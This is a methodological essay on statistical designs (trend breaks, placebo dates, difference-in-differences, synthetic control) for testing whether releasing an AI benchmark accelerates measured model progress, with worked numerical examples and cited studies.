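The same scores can follow a straight line on one scale and bend on another. A trend in raw percentages is straight only if each further percentage point takes the same improvement in ability, which depends on how the benchmark's builders mixed easy and hard questions. Using log-odds assumes instead that a given improvement in ability always adds the same amount to the log-odds, whether the model starts at 5% or 50%.

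Ho and colleagues fitted an S-curve that extends the second assumption to many benchmarks at once and puts them on a common capability scale. Rearranging their equation gives a model's capability as C = D + (log-odds of the score)/α, where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. On a single benchmark, capability is therefore the log-odds shifted and rescaled by constants, so using it cannot make a trend any straighter than it is in log-odds.

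The advantage comes from using other benchmarks. A model that scored 0% on FrontierMath may have scored 40% on an easier test, which can be used to estimate C. With estimates of D and α for the new benchmark, the equation predicts a score even for a model that nobody can run any more. The benchmarks must have enough models in common, and Ho and colleagues drop any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

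The prediction is weakest for new benchmarks, where nearly all the scores are low. A model with C = 2 scores 12% on a benchmark with D = 3 and α = 2, but also on one with D = 2.5 and α = 4, so a researcher cannot tell from this score which pair is right. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimate, the best model a year later would have C = 2.55. It would score 29% under the first pair and 55% under the second. If the researcher uses the first pair and the second is correct, they will mistake 26 points of general progress for an effect of the release. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think their own difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high.

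The scale also reduces capability to a single number, but developers' models have different strengths. Claude models tend to do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. A new Claude model could therefore score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark even if the benchmark's release had no effect.

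*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a more basic objection. The apparent size of each step in capability depends on the S-curve, and the statistical model assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, shifted and stretched. Without that assumption, the data can rank models but not show how far apart they are. Lewis suggests that this could explain why progress seemed to speed up in 2024. Many new benchmarks at that time tested reasoning, the new models' main strength, and they separated models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks did. He calls this evidence far from conclusive. The dependence on the curve is still a serious problem for a study of releases, because adding a new benchmark to the index can change the scale on which researchers measure that benchmark's effect.

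Time horizons use a more familiar unit, the time a task takes people, but equal increases in that time are not equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 2 to 30 minutes with little improvement in ability. METR estimates a time horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, so a benchmark released between them could seem to have sped up progress when it had not.

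Other errors matter less to a study of trends. ErnestScribbler (2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*) found that a consistent error in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but an error that grew with task difficulty would. METR's human times may contain such an error if METR gave the harder tasks to faster people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

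The result still depends on the choice of scale when it is expressed as the number of months by which release brought progress forward, because a straight line fitted to the earlier scores as percentages reaches a given score on a different date than one fitted to their log-odds.

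## Testing for a break in the trend at release

Researchers can fit one line to the scores of models from before a benchmark's release and another to the scores of models from after it, then check whether scores jumped or began rising faster at the release date. Public health researchers call this design an interrupted time series. The apparent effect of the release is the gap between the later scores and an extension of the earlier line. The test can show when progress changed, but it can't identify the cause.

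### The regression

The usual equation, applied to benchmark scores, is:

log-odds of score = a + b × time + c × after + d × (time since release × after) + error

Each model is one row of data. Time is the model's release month, counted from the start of the study, and "after" is 0 for models older than the benchmark and 1 for newer ones. The coefficient a is the level at the start of the study, b is the monthly rise before the benchmark's release, c is any immediate jump at that release, and d is any change in the monthly rise afterward. The apparent effect m months after the benchmark's release is therefore c + d × m, in log-odds.

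In an invented example, the score is 20% when the benchmark comes out. Its log-odds rise by 0.10 a month before the release and by 0.16 a month afterwards, with no jump, so c is 0 and d is 0.06.

| Months after release | Score if the old slope had continued | Actual score | Gap in points | Months pulled forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.2% | 28.8% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 31.3% | 39.5% | 8.2 | 3.6 |
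| 12 | 45.4% | 63.0% | 17.7 | 7.2 |
| 24 | 73.4% | 92.1% | 18.7 | 14.4 |

A year after release, the log-odds are 0.72 higher than the old trend predicts (12 months × 0.06 a month). At the old pace of 0.10 a month, that puts progress 7.2 months ahead. By the end of the second year the lead has doubled to 14.4 months, but the gap in percentage points has hardly grown because the score is approaching 100%.

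A study that reports only the jump, c, or only the change in slope, d, can miss most of an effect. In the example c is zero, so a test for a jump alone would miss the effect entirely. A different benchmark could reach the same score after a year through a jump of 0.36 and a slope change of 0.03. After two years, though, its release would have pulled progress forward by 10.8 months, compared with 14.4 in the example. A jump may come from a quick response, such as fine-tuning on the answer format, or from a change in how the testers run the benchmark, while a lasting change in slope fits better with sustained work on the ability.

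Researchers should decide which kind of change to expect before they look at the scores. In *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, a standard tutorial, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) warn that choosing the kind of change from the data makes researchers more likely to mistake chance fluctuations for an effect. Their worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Earlier evidence indicated that the acute heart risks of passive smoking fade quickly, so they tested for an immediate drop in hospital admissions for acute coronary events and found one of 11%. They had 59 monthly counts, each of several hundred admissions or more. Benchmark researchers rarely have nearly that much data, and they have no comparable evidence about how quickly an effect should appear.

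The last term of the equation must count time from the release. The tutorial originally counted it from the start of the study, but Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) replaced that version in a *Corrigendum* because it could be misread. If the release in the invented example came in month 24 of the study, the original equation would fit the same lines but give c as −1.44 (−0.06 × 24), which a reader could easily mistake for a sharp drop in scores at release.

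### Which models to count, and from when

A researcher can fit the line to every model or only to those that set a new best score. The second option leaves far fewer data points. In one analysis by Epoch AI of its combined capabilities index, only 17 of the 149 models set a new best.

Using every model gives more data but lets the mix of models affect the trend. On 9 July 2026, for example, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, which Epoch AI scores at 161, 159 and 156 on its index. If developers start releasing more small, cheap versions after a benchmark comes out, the average score may rise more slowly even while the best scores rise faster. One compromise is to include only each developer's main releases.

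Filling in the days between new records doesn't solve the shortage of data. A daily series has 365 values a year, but most of them repeat the scores of the last few record-setting models or interpolate between them.

The first models released after a benchmark usually cannot have responded to it. A model that comes out three weeks later was probably almost finished when the benchmark appeared. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that leading developers typically improve on their own best score every 2.6 to 4.8 months. A study could therefore leave out the first few months after release, or start the "after" period later. Otherwise it averages months when developers could not have responded with months when they could, and may understate the change in pace.

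The right delay to allow after release depends on how the benchmark affects progress. Fine-tuning on similar tasks could affect scores within a few months, while a new base model may take a year or more. Researchers should choose the main delay in advance, because picking the one that gives the largest effect is another way of fitting the hypothesis to the data. They should then report how the estimate changes with other delays.

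### Scores that are not independent

Ordinary regression treats errors as unrelated to each other, but in a time series neighbouring errors tend to be alike, which is called autocorrelation. A best-so-far series is especially prone to it because one unusually good model holds the record for months. If the researcher ignores autocorrelation, the margins of error are usually too narrow and a random drift can look like a break.

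Researchers can check for autocorrelation with the Breusch–Godfrey test, which looks for patterns in the errors left over after fitting the lines. *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures*, a study of chickenpox in the Chinese city of Shengzhou, found strong autocorrelation this way and corrected its margins of error with the Newey–West method. That study had many years of monthly counts, but with 17 record-setting models, neither the test nor the correction is very reliable.

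Models from the same developer are not independent either. A common remedy is to cluster the errors by developer, which allows for any pattern of similarity within each company. But clustered margins of error tend to be too narrow when there are few groups, and only a handful of companies build leading models. The number of observations can also overstate the real sample size. *EconEvals* (2025), which tests language models on economic decisions, regresses score on release date using 96 observations from only eight models. Running each model more often would measure its score more precisely but would not increase the number of models.

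### Placebo dates

A more direct check is to repeat the whole analysis at false release dates, when nothing relevant happened. If the real date gives a slope change of 0.06 and many false dates give changes just as large, the result is not evidence of a release effect. If 19 false dates all give smaller changes, the real date ranks first of 20, which roughly meets the usual 5% significance threshold. The evidence is weaker if the dates are close together, because their analyses share most of their data. Each analysis at a false date should also leave out scores from after the real release, or a true effect will distort the comparison.

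*Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (Brogly and McElroy, 2025) shows how many apparent breaks this check can rule out. Brogly and McElroy tested 175 features of language in 451 million headlines and links for a lasting change after the launch of ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. Of the 104 features that seemed to change, 91 had also seemed to change after earlier models were announced, including Gopher, which the public could not use. Only 13 passed the check. Brogly and McElroy did not correct for autocorrelation, which probably contributed to the false breaks, and more data of the same kind would not have prevented them.

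Tests at false dates have also led researchers not to claim an effect of item exposure. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compared models' success on programming problems from before and after each model's training cutoff. For one version of DeepSeek-V3, the differences were clearest at false cutoffs in April and May 2024, not at the real one in July, so the study did not claim to have detected an effect for that model.

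Placebo dates also help when the trend is curved. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve (an S-curve with a longer upper tail) to the best-so-far scores on each benchmark. A standard logistic curve running from 0% to 100% is a straight line in log-odds, but a Gompertz curve's slope in log-odds falls by 31% between a score of 20% and a score of 50%. A benchmark that followed a Gompertz curve would therefore seem to slow down after release even if the release had no effect. If progress is gradually accelerating, the test instead finds a speed-up at almost any date. Similar results at many placebo dates suggest that the trend is curved and that the release is not a special point on it.

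### How large an effect the test can detect

The pace rises by 60% in the invented example, yet a study could easily miss a change that large. Suppose researchers have one score a month for a year on each side of the release, and scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds (about seven points for a score near 50%). The standard error of d is then about 0.035, so the true change of 0.06 is only 1.7 standard errors. A study like this would find a statistically significant effect only about one time in three, so a null result would be weak evidence that the release had no effect.

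Two years of monthly scores on each side of the release would cut the standard error to about 0.013 and make detection almost certain. But the score would rise from 2% to 92% over those four years, and scores are least reliable near the floor and ceiling. These calculations assume independent errors, so autocorrelation would weaken the one-year study further.

Simulations by Ho and colleagues look more encouraging. They generated artificial models and benchmarks, doubled the pace of progress at a chosen date, and tested whether their method could detect the change. A typical setup had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model scored on a quarter of them. With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times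 as long. Detection was also 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

However, the method raised many false alarms. When the simulated pace did not change, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If it were used on 100 releases, 20 of which doubled the pace of progress, it would wrongly flag about 30 of the other 80. Even if it found all 20 real effects, most of the accelerations it reported would be false.

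The problem arises partly because the method searches for the most likely break date. A release study fixes the date in advance, so it is less likely to find a break by chance. But a real break is harder to detect in a release study, because it has one benchmark, compared with 30 in the simulation, and most releases probably fall far short of doubling the pace of progress.

Power also depends on having enough scores on both sides of the release. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared models whose training data ended before a benchmark's release with models whose data ended after it. For most benchmarks, none of its 12 models had a cutoff before the release. A stable difference appeared only for a benchmark released midway through the range of cutoffs, where older and newer models overlapped in ability.

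### The acceleration of 2024

Even a clear break may have a cause other than the benchmark. AI progress as a whole seems to have sped up during 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Any benchmark released around then will tend to show faster progress afterwards.

In April 2026, Epoch AI examined the acceleration using four measures: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to each measure. Three used straight lines: one line throughout, a line with at most one break, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five were smooth curves that could steepen over time: log-augmented, quadratic, power-law, exponential, and hyperbolic, which rises to infinity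 at a finite date.

The analysts built each series in four ways to check that the result did not depend on the choice of models. They used the models that set a new record, the main numbered releases of three large developers, the best score on each day, and a daily series that rose gradually between records. The gradual series helps avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. They then fitted each curve to the earlier data and measured how well it predicted the next six months.

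Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration under this procedure. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep. Several smooth curves did almost as well, so the data are not enough to tell whether progress sped up suddenly or gradually. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a break. Its tasks also allow only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

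The date of the break is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected lines to the 17 record-setting models mentioned above and put the break at 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. For METR's time horizons, the same page puts the break in October 2024. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with progress going from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, but they used much of the same data, so their result is not independent confirmation.

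An April break seems too early for reasoning models to have caused it, since OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. But two connected lines cannot include a jump. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines and found progress of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. When o1-preview came out, the line for reasoning models was already about 4.7 points higher, equal to nearly nine months of progress at the slower rate. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A method that leaves out the jump could therefore date a September change several months too early. The same error can occur in a release study that leaves out c.

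The figures from Ho and colleagues show how badly this could mislead a study of a single benchmark. In their equation, the slope of a benchmark's log-odds is the rate of capability growth multiplied by α, the benchmark's sensitivity to capability. If α is 2, the 2024 acceleration raises the slope from 0.059 to 0.115 a month. A study of a benchmark released that April would find a slope change of 0.056, nearly the same as in the invented example, even if the release had no effect.

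Adding a second break to the regression can help separate the effects of two events if they are far enough apart. The Shengzhou study included one break for a new vaccination schedule in July 2014 and another for public health measures that began in January 2020, with five and a half years of data between them. SWE-bench Verified came out only 30 days before o1-preview, so no regression on that benchmark's scores alone can separate the effects of the two releases. A study would need similar benchmarks released at other times.

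The acceleration may also differ between subjects. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models by trial and error, so a coding benchmark from 2024 probably needs a larger correction than a test of essay writing. These estimates may change, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a new statistical model for the capabilities index on 4 November 2026, after all of the analyses above.

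### Release dates that builders choose

Benchmark builders choose release dates based partly on the progress they expect, which economists call endogenous timing. They follow the same research as developers and want a test that current models fail but future models might pass. A good time to release a test of coding agents, for example, is when coding agents are starting to work. Scores would then rise quickly after the release even if the benchmark had no effect, and a researcher using a trend-break test would wrongly attribute that rise to the benchmark.

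The release dates that Ho and colleagues collected fit this account. Of the 39 benchmarks they list, 22 came out in April 2024 or later, and only one came out between November 2022 and March 2024. Two tests of coding agents, Terminal-Bench and GSO-Bench, came out ten days apart in May 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 between them. The list exaggerates the pattern, however, because Epoch AI prioritized benchmarks that models had not yet mastered, which tend to be recent. We also can't tell from the dates what the builders were thinking.

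Builders may instead publish because progress has stalled, perhaps hoping that a prize will revive it. This also tends to make a release look effective, because if the stall had temporary causes, progress would probably have recovered anyway. Studies of job training face the same difficulty, because people often enrol just after losing work, when their earnings are likely to recover with or without the course.

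Researchers can check whether scores on the new benchmark began rising faster shortly before its release. If the change came three months before anyone outside the team knew about the benchmark, the release cannot have caused it. This check requires scores for several models from those months, and it cannot rule out another cause if faster progress happens to begin just after publication.

Studying releases that follow a fixed schedule would be better. Organisers of annual competitions publish new problems each year whether or not AI is about to improve. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) used annual benchmarks to validate a measure of contamination. Across six models, the measure was typically 5 to 15 percentage points higher for editions from before a model's training cutoff than for later ones. But a new edition mainly adds new questions, since developers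 already know the format and the kind of task. These release dates are therefore useful for studying item exposure, but much less useful for studying task preparation or publicity.

### Published tests at release dates

No published study seems to have tested whether the trend in leading models' scores changed when a benchmark was released. Several studies could be mistaken for such a test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), for instance, compared 60 benchmarks and found that age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of how far models had exhausted them. Models have had more time to improve on older benchmarks, so age would predict this even if no release had ever affected progress.

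Other studies look for a break at a model's training cutoff. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems that Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, had published after their cutoffs. Such studies compare the same model's results on older and newer questions, so they concern exposure to the questions rather than how fast new models improve.

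The nearest thing to a test at release dates is a check in *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models learn. The researchers took eight small models with the same design, each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024, and tested them on questions from benchmarks released between 2018 and 2021, including ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU. If copies of the questions had spread across the web after release, models trained on later pages should have given the correct answers a higher probability. The analysis allowed for differences between questions and for changes between years that affected all the benchmarks.

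Su and colleagues found no improvement linked to release. The models gave correct answers a slightly lower probability after release, and the margin over wrong answers did not change detectably. The benchmarks ARC, MMLU and PIQA followed the same year-to-year pattern despite their different release years. Su and colleagues also searched a sample of the training text for long word sequences shared with the questions. They found matches for only 2% to 3% of questions in the groups they compared, mostly from source material such as WikiHow articles.

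This is reasonable evidence that ordinary web pages did not help these small models much with the answers. It is weak evidence about larger models, which memorise more of their training data. More importantly, nobody fine-tuned the eight models for a benchmark, used them to compete for a place on a leaderboard or changed their design in response to a low score. The check therefore covers none of the ways a release could make AI more capable.

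## Subtracting general progress with comparison benchmarks

A break in a benchmark's trend may come from its release or from something that sped up AI in general, such as the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. If AI in general sped up, progress should also speed up on similar tests that were not released at that time. Researchers can then subtract the speed-up on those tests from the speed-up on the released benchmark, a method economists call difference-in-differences. In a classic case cited in *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021), Card and Krueger estimated how New Jersey's minimum wage increase affected jobs in the state's fast-food restaurants, using Pennsylvania as the comparison.

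For a benchmark release, the calculation is:

effect on slope = (change in slope on the released benchmark) − (change in slope on the comparison tests)

Each slope is the monthly rise in log-odds, and both changes cover the same months.

### One release and several comparison tests

In the invented example for the trend-break test, the released benchmark's slope rose from 0.10 to 0.16 a month. Suppose the slope for a group of comparison benchmarks rose by 0.04 over the same period.

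| | Slope before release | Slope after release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Comparison tests | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Difference | | | 0.02 |

Without the release, the benchmark's expected slope is now 0.14 log-odds a month. Starting from 20%, it would have reached 57.3% after a year. The actual score was 63.0%, so the estimated effect shrinks from 17.7 points to 5.7. The gap is 0.24 in log-odds (12 months × 0.02), which equals 1.7 months of progress at 0.14 a month, compared with 7.2 months from the trend-break test alone.

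Subtracting can make the estimate more or less precise. With one score a month for a year before and after the release, the standard error of the slope change on the released benchmark was about 0.035. If a single comparison benchmark has equally large but unrelated scatter, the standard error of the difference is 0.050. But a model that does unusually well on one benchmark often does unusually well on similar ones, and subtracting cancels this shared scatter. If the scatter on the two benchmarks has a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.022. An effect of 0.02 is too small to detect in either case.

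### The parallel-trends assumption

The subtraction is valid only if, without the release, progress on the released benchmark would have sped up as much as progress on the comparison tests did. This is a version of the parallel-trends assumption. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual form, which is that the average outcomes of the two groups would have moved in parallel without the treatment. The assumption is less strict when comparing changes in slope, because the tests may improve at different speeds as long as those speeds would have changed by the same amount without the release.

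Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, call the assumption "fundamentally untestable", since it concerns what would have happened after the treatment date without the treatment. Earlier data can still count against it. Researchers can run older models on both sets of tests to see whether progress on the two sped up and slowed down together before the release. If it didn't, there is little reason to expect that it would have done so afterwards.

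Passing this check is weak evidence when there are few older models. Suppose a researcher has one score a month for the year before release, splits the year in half, and checks whether the pace changed by the same amount on the released benchmark and one comparison test. If the scores scatter as much as before and the two tests are uncorrelated, the standard error of that check is about 0.14, seven times the effect in the example. Roth and colleagues add that continuing only when the check passes can distort the results, because some samples pass by luck.

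A more informative approach they describe is to assume that any departure from parallel trends after the treatment is no larger than the largest one before it. Suppose that, in a long series of older scores, the two paces never shifted apart by more than 0.01 a month. The effect in the example would then lie between 0.01 and 0.03, or between 0.8 and 2.8 months. If the paces had once shifted apart by 0.02, the range would include zero.

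The result also depends on the scale used to measure gains. Suppose a comparison test rises from 50% to 60% while the released benchmark rises from 10% to 17%. In percentage points, the released benchmark gained less than the comparison, so the release seems to have slowed progress. In log-odds, a gain equal to the comparison's would have raised the released benchmark from 10% to only 14.3%, so the release seems to have helped. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) shows that the choice of scale is harmless only if a parallel-trends condition holds for the whole distribution of untreated outcomes, not just their average. This condition is unlikely to hold for two tests with very different starting scores.

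Even in log-odds, scores on some tests can rise more sharply with ability than scores on others. In the equation that Ho and colleagues use, a general speed-up multiplies every test's slope by the same factor. If the comparison tests' slope in the example had risen from 0.20 to 0.24, that factor would be 1.2. The expected slope on the released benchmark would then be 0.12, and the release effect would be 0.04, twice the original estimate.

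Comparison tests should therefore measure an ability similar to the one the new benchmark measures. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that the best 2% of models with 13 billion parameters could reach at the start and end of the period its data covers. That score rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest problems in MATH, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge. In log-odds, the rise in mathematics was more than three times as large. A researcher who compared a new mathematics benchmark with a knowledge test could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the release.

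Zhang and colleagues also ran a test close to this design. They asked whether models released after 6 February 2025 did better on AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, than their scores on an older test, MATH-500, would predict. Their regression was:

log-odds of AIME score = a + β × (log-odds of MATH-500 score) + γ × after + error

Here "after" is 1 for models released after that date and 0 for earlier ones. The coefficient β accounts for the two tests responding to ability at different rates. A positive γ would mean that the later models did better on AIME 2025 than expected. Across 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and Zhang and colleagues could not rule out a modest effect.

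The design could miss an effect because every model in it came out after MATH-500 did. If developers of the newer models had also trained harder for MATH-500, scores on it would have risen along with AIME scores. The design could also overstate an effect, since reasoning models had become common by 2025 and may have gained more on hard competition problems than on easier ones. Because AIME is an annual contest with a familiar format, the regression is better evidence about exposure to the 2025 questions than about the effect of releasing a new kind of benchmark.

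### Many releases at different dates

When a study covers several benchmarks released at different times, one outside event is less likely to explain the whole result. Researchers usually show such data in an event-study plot. The horizontal axis shows the number of months before or after each benchmark's release, and the vertical axis shows how far its score has pulled ahead of the comparison tests since just before that release. If the assumptions hold, the points before release lie close to zero. After release, a sudden step suggests a one-off gain, and a steady climb suggests a lasting increase in the pace of progress.

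Many researchers would instead summarise the data with a two-way fixed-effects regression. This gives each benchmark its own constant, gives each date its own constant, and adds a single coefficient for "already released". The coefficient can be badly wrong when effects grow over time. Suppose two benchmarks each gain an extra 0.02 a month from their release, as in the example. After removing general progress, their log-odds are:

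| | Month 0 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A, released just after month 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Benchmark B, released just after month 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The true effects are 0.24 after one year and 0.48 after two, but the regression gives 0.12. *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) shows that the regression coefficient is a weighted average of every comparison between two groups over two periods. Here there are two such comparisons, weighted equally. The first compares A with the unreleased B during the first year and gives the correct effect, 0.24. The second compares B with A during the second year and gives zero, because A is still gaining from its own release.

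The estimate can have the wrong sign. If A's effect had grown to 0.84 by month 24, the regression would give −0.06, although both releases raised scores. The regression gives A's second-year effect a weight of −½, so the larger that effect is, the lower the estimate. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) derives a similar result for a related regression, in which only long-run effects can receive negative weights. For benchmarks, those effects are probably the largest, because developers need time to respond.

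The remedy is to compare each newly released benchmark only with tests that are still unreleased. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect for each release date and each later date:

effect at date t of a release at date g = (average change since just before g on benchmarks released at g) − (average change over the same months on tests still unreleased at t)

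They then average these effects by time since release, which gives the points for an event-study plot. In the example, this method uses only the first-year comparison and recovers the correct 0.24. It cannot estimate A's second-year effect, because by then B is public too. Goodman-Bacon (2019) warns in *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* that such methods shorten the follow-up this way. He also suggests fitting a change in slope when effects grow steadily.

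The choice of method can change a study's conclusion. Callaway and Sant'Anna reanalysed the effect of US state minimum wage increases between 2001 and 2007 on teenage employment. They found no fall in employment with a two-way regression that compared states within the same region, but they did find one with their own method. They advised caution about the result because their check of earlier trends gave evidence against parallel trends.

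Benchmarks released later are useful comparisons. For example, a study of a 2024 benchmark can use one published in 2026, if researchers can still run models from 2023 to 2025 on it. Developers could not have optimized those models for the 2026 benchmark, and the models' scores on it are unlikely to be near the maximum. However, if its builders kept only questions that the models of late 2025 got wrong, those models' scores are too low. Progress on the 2026 benchmark then appears to slow, and the study overestimates the effect of the 2024 release.

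### Building a comparison from several tests

When no single test resembles the released benchmark, synthetic control can combine several into a better comparison. The method uses a weighted average of the comparison units, called donors, and researchers choose the weights so that the average matches the treated unit before the treatment. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. Abadie helped to develop the method and used it to study California's 1988 tobacco-control programme.

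Suppose the new benchmark asks models to write programs that answer scientific questions, and its slope before release is 0.10 a month. A pure coding test has a slope of 0.14 and a science test has a slope of 0.06, so weighting them equally matches the new benchmark's slope. If the coding test then speeds up to 0.20 and the science test to 0.08, the synthetic comparison rises at 0.14 a month, a general speed-up of 0.04. Using the coding test alone would have put the general speed-up at 0.06, and the release effect would have disappeared.

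The weighted average of the donors must match the new benchmark's level as well as its slope, which is often difficult. The Tax Policy Center notes in its review of the method that the treated unit has to lie within the range of the donors. If models score 20% on the new benchmark and more than 50% on every older test, no weighted average of the older tests will be as low as 20%. Researchers can instead match changes in log-odds since a starting date, or add later benchmarks that are as hard as the new one.

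A close match may also be luck, since many different sets of weights can fit a series of five or six old models. With a longer series, researchers can guard against this by fitting the weights on the first half of the pre-treatment period and checking the predictions on the second half, as Abadie describes. They can also repeat the analysis on each donor as if it were the released benchmark. With nine donors, the real release can at best rank first of ten, so this check can't produce a p-value below 0.1.

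### When preparing for one test improves others

All these methods assume that releasing a benchmark does not affect scores on the comparison tests, which is doubtful for AI benchmarks. A developer who trains a model to fix software bugs for one benchmark will probably also raise its scores on other coding tests. If those tests are the comparison, subtracting their gains removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

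In the example, the comparison tests sped up by 0.04 a month. The estimate depends on how much of this the release itself caused:

| Share of the comparison tests' speed-up caused by the release | Expected slope without the release | Expected score after a year | Effect in points | Months pulled forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 57.3% | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Half | 0.12 | 51.3% | 11.7 | 4.0 |
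| All | 0.10 | 45.4% | 17.7 | 7.2 |

If the other assumptions hold, the effect of releasing a benchmark lies between the difference-in-differences estimate (the lower end) and the simple trend-break estimate (the upper end), so it is useful for a study to report both. The difference between the two also matters for policy, because improvements that spread to other tests are more likely to reflect a real gain in ability.

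The true effect could also lie below this range if developers moved staff and computing power from work that would have improved scores on the comparison tests to work on the new benchmark. Scores on the comparison tests would then rise more slowly than they would have without the release, so subtracting their progress would exaggerate the release's effect.

Choosing comparison tests from a distant subject reduces spillover but makes parallel trends less plausible. The reduction may be small, because scores on most tests are closely related. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues) found that a single factor of general capability explained much of the variation between models, even on many benchmarks meant to measure safety.

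The more recent *One Capability or Many?* analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. Much of the overlap still seems to remain after adjusting every score for release date. The factor's share was then 59.6%, and the estimate is uncertain enough that the share may not have dropped at all.

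This overlap makes it easier to predict what a score would have been without a release. In the same study, a simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on tests of paid work and multi-step tool use. An effect confined to one benchmark would have to be detected in the remaining 23%, which also includes noise. But the correlations can't show why scores on different tests rise and fall together. The cause could be general ability, or preparation for one test that also improves scores on others.

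Two benchmarks can also rank models in the same order but show different rates of progress. *One Capability or Many?* cites a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998) but shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year. A high correlation between two benchmarks therefore doesn't establish parallel trends.

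### Comparison tests near their ceiling

Older tests are easy to find and have plenty of scores, but models may have little room left to improve on them. Converting scores to log-odds corrects for this only if the highest possible score is 100%. Suppose 10% of a comparison test's questions are faulty, so no model can score above 90%. On the sound questions, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 0.10 a month before the release and 0.14 a month afterwards, as in the example. The measured score then goes from 49% a year before the release to 72% at the release and 86% a year later.

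In log-odds, those scores rise by 0.081 a month before the release and 0.072 afterwards. Progress on the test seems to slow slightly, even though ability was improving faster than before. Using the test as the comparison would put the release effect at about 0.07 a month, more than three times the correct 0.02. Researchers can avoid this error by estimating the real ceiling and rescaling the scores, or by dropping a comparison test once models get close to its ceiling.

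### Using a capability index as the comparison

Alternatively, a researcher could use an index such as Epoch AI's, which combines many benchmarks into one estimate of general progress. They would predict each model's score on the new benchmark from its position on the index and treat any excess as the release effect. This would underestimate the effect if developers also trained for the benchmarks in the index, because that training would have raised the index too. In the extreme case where scores on every benchmark in the index rose as much from its release as scores on the new benchmark did, the estimated effect would be zero.

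Benchmark builders can distort the index as well. Lewis, who suggested that new reasoning benchmarks could explain the apparent acceleration of 2024, calls this "measure endogeneity", meaning that the measuring tool depends on the models it measures. He thinks something similar could have happened to METR's time horizons, because progress sped up at about the time models moved from a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones.

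In the comments under the post, a reader named Charlie asked how to test this and suggested two changes to the index. One was to estimate each model's capability only from benchmarks older than the model. The other was to let a benchmark's sensitivity to capability (α in the equation used by Ho and colleagues) differ between models released before the benchmark and models released after it.

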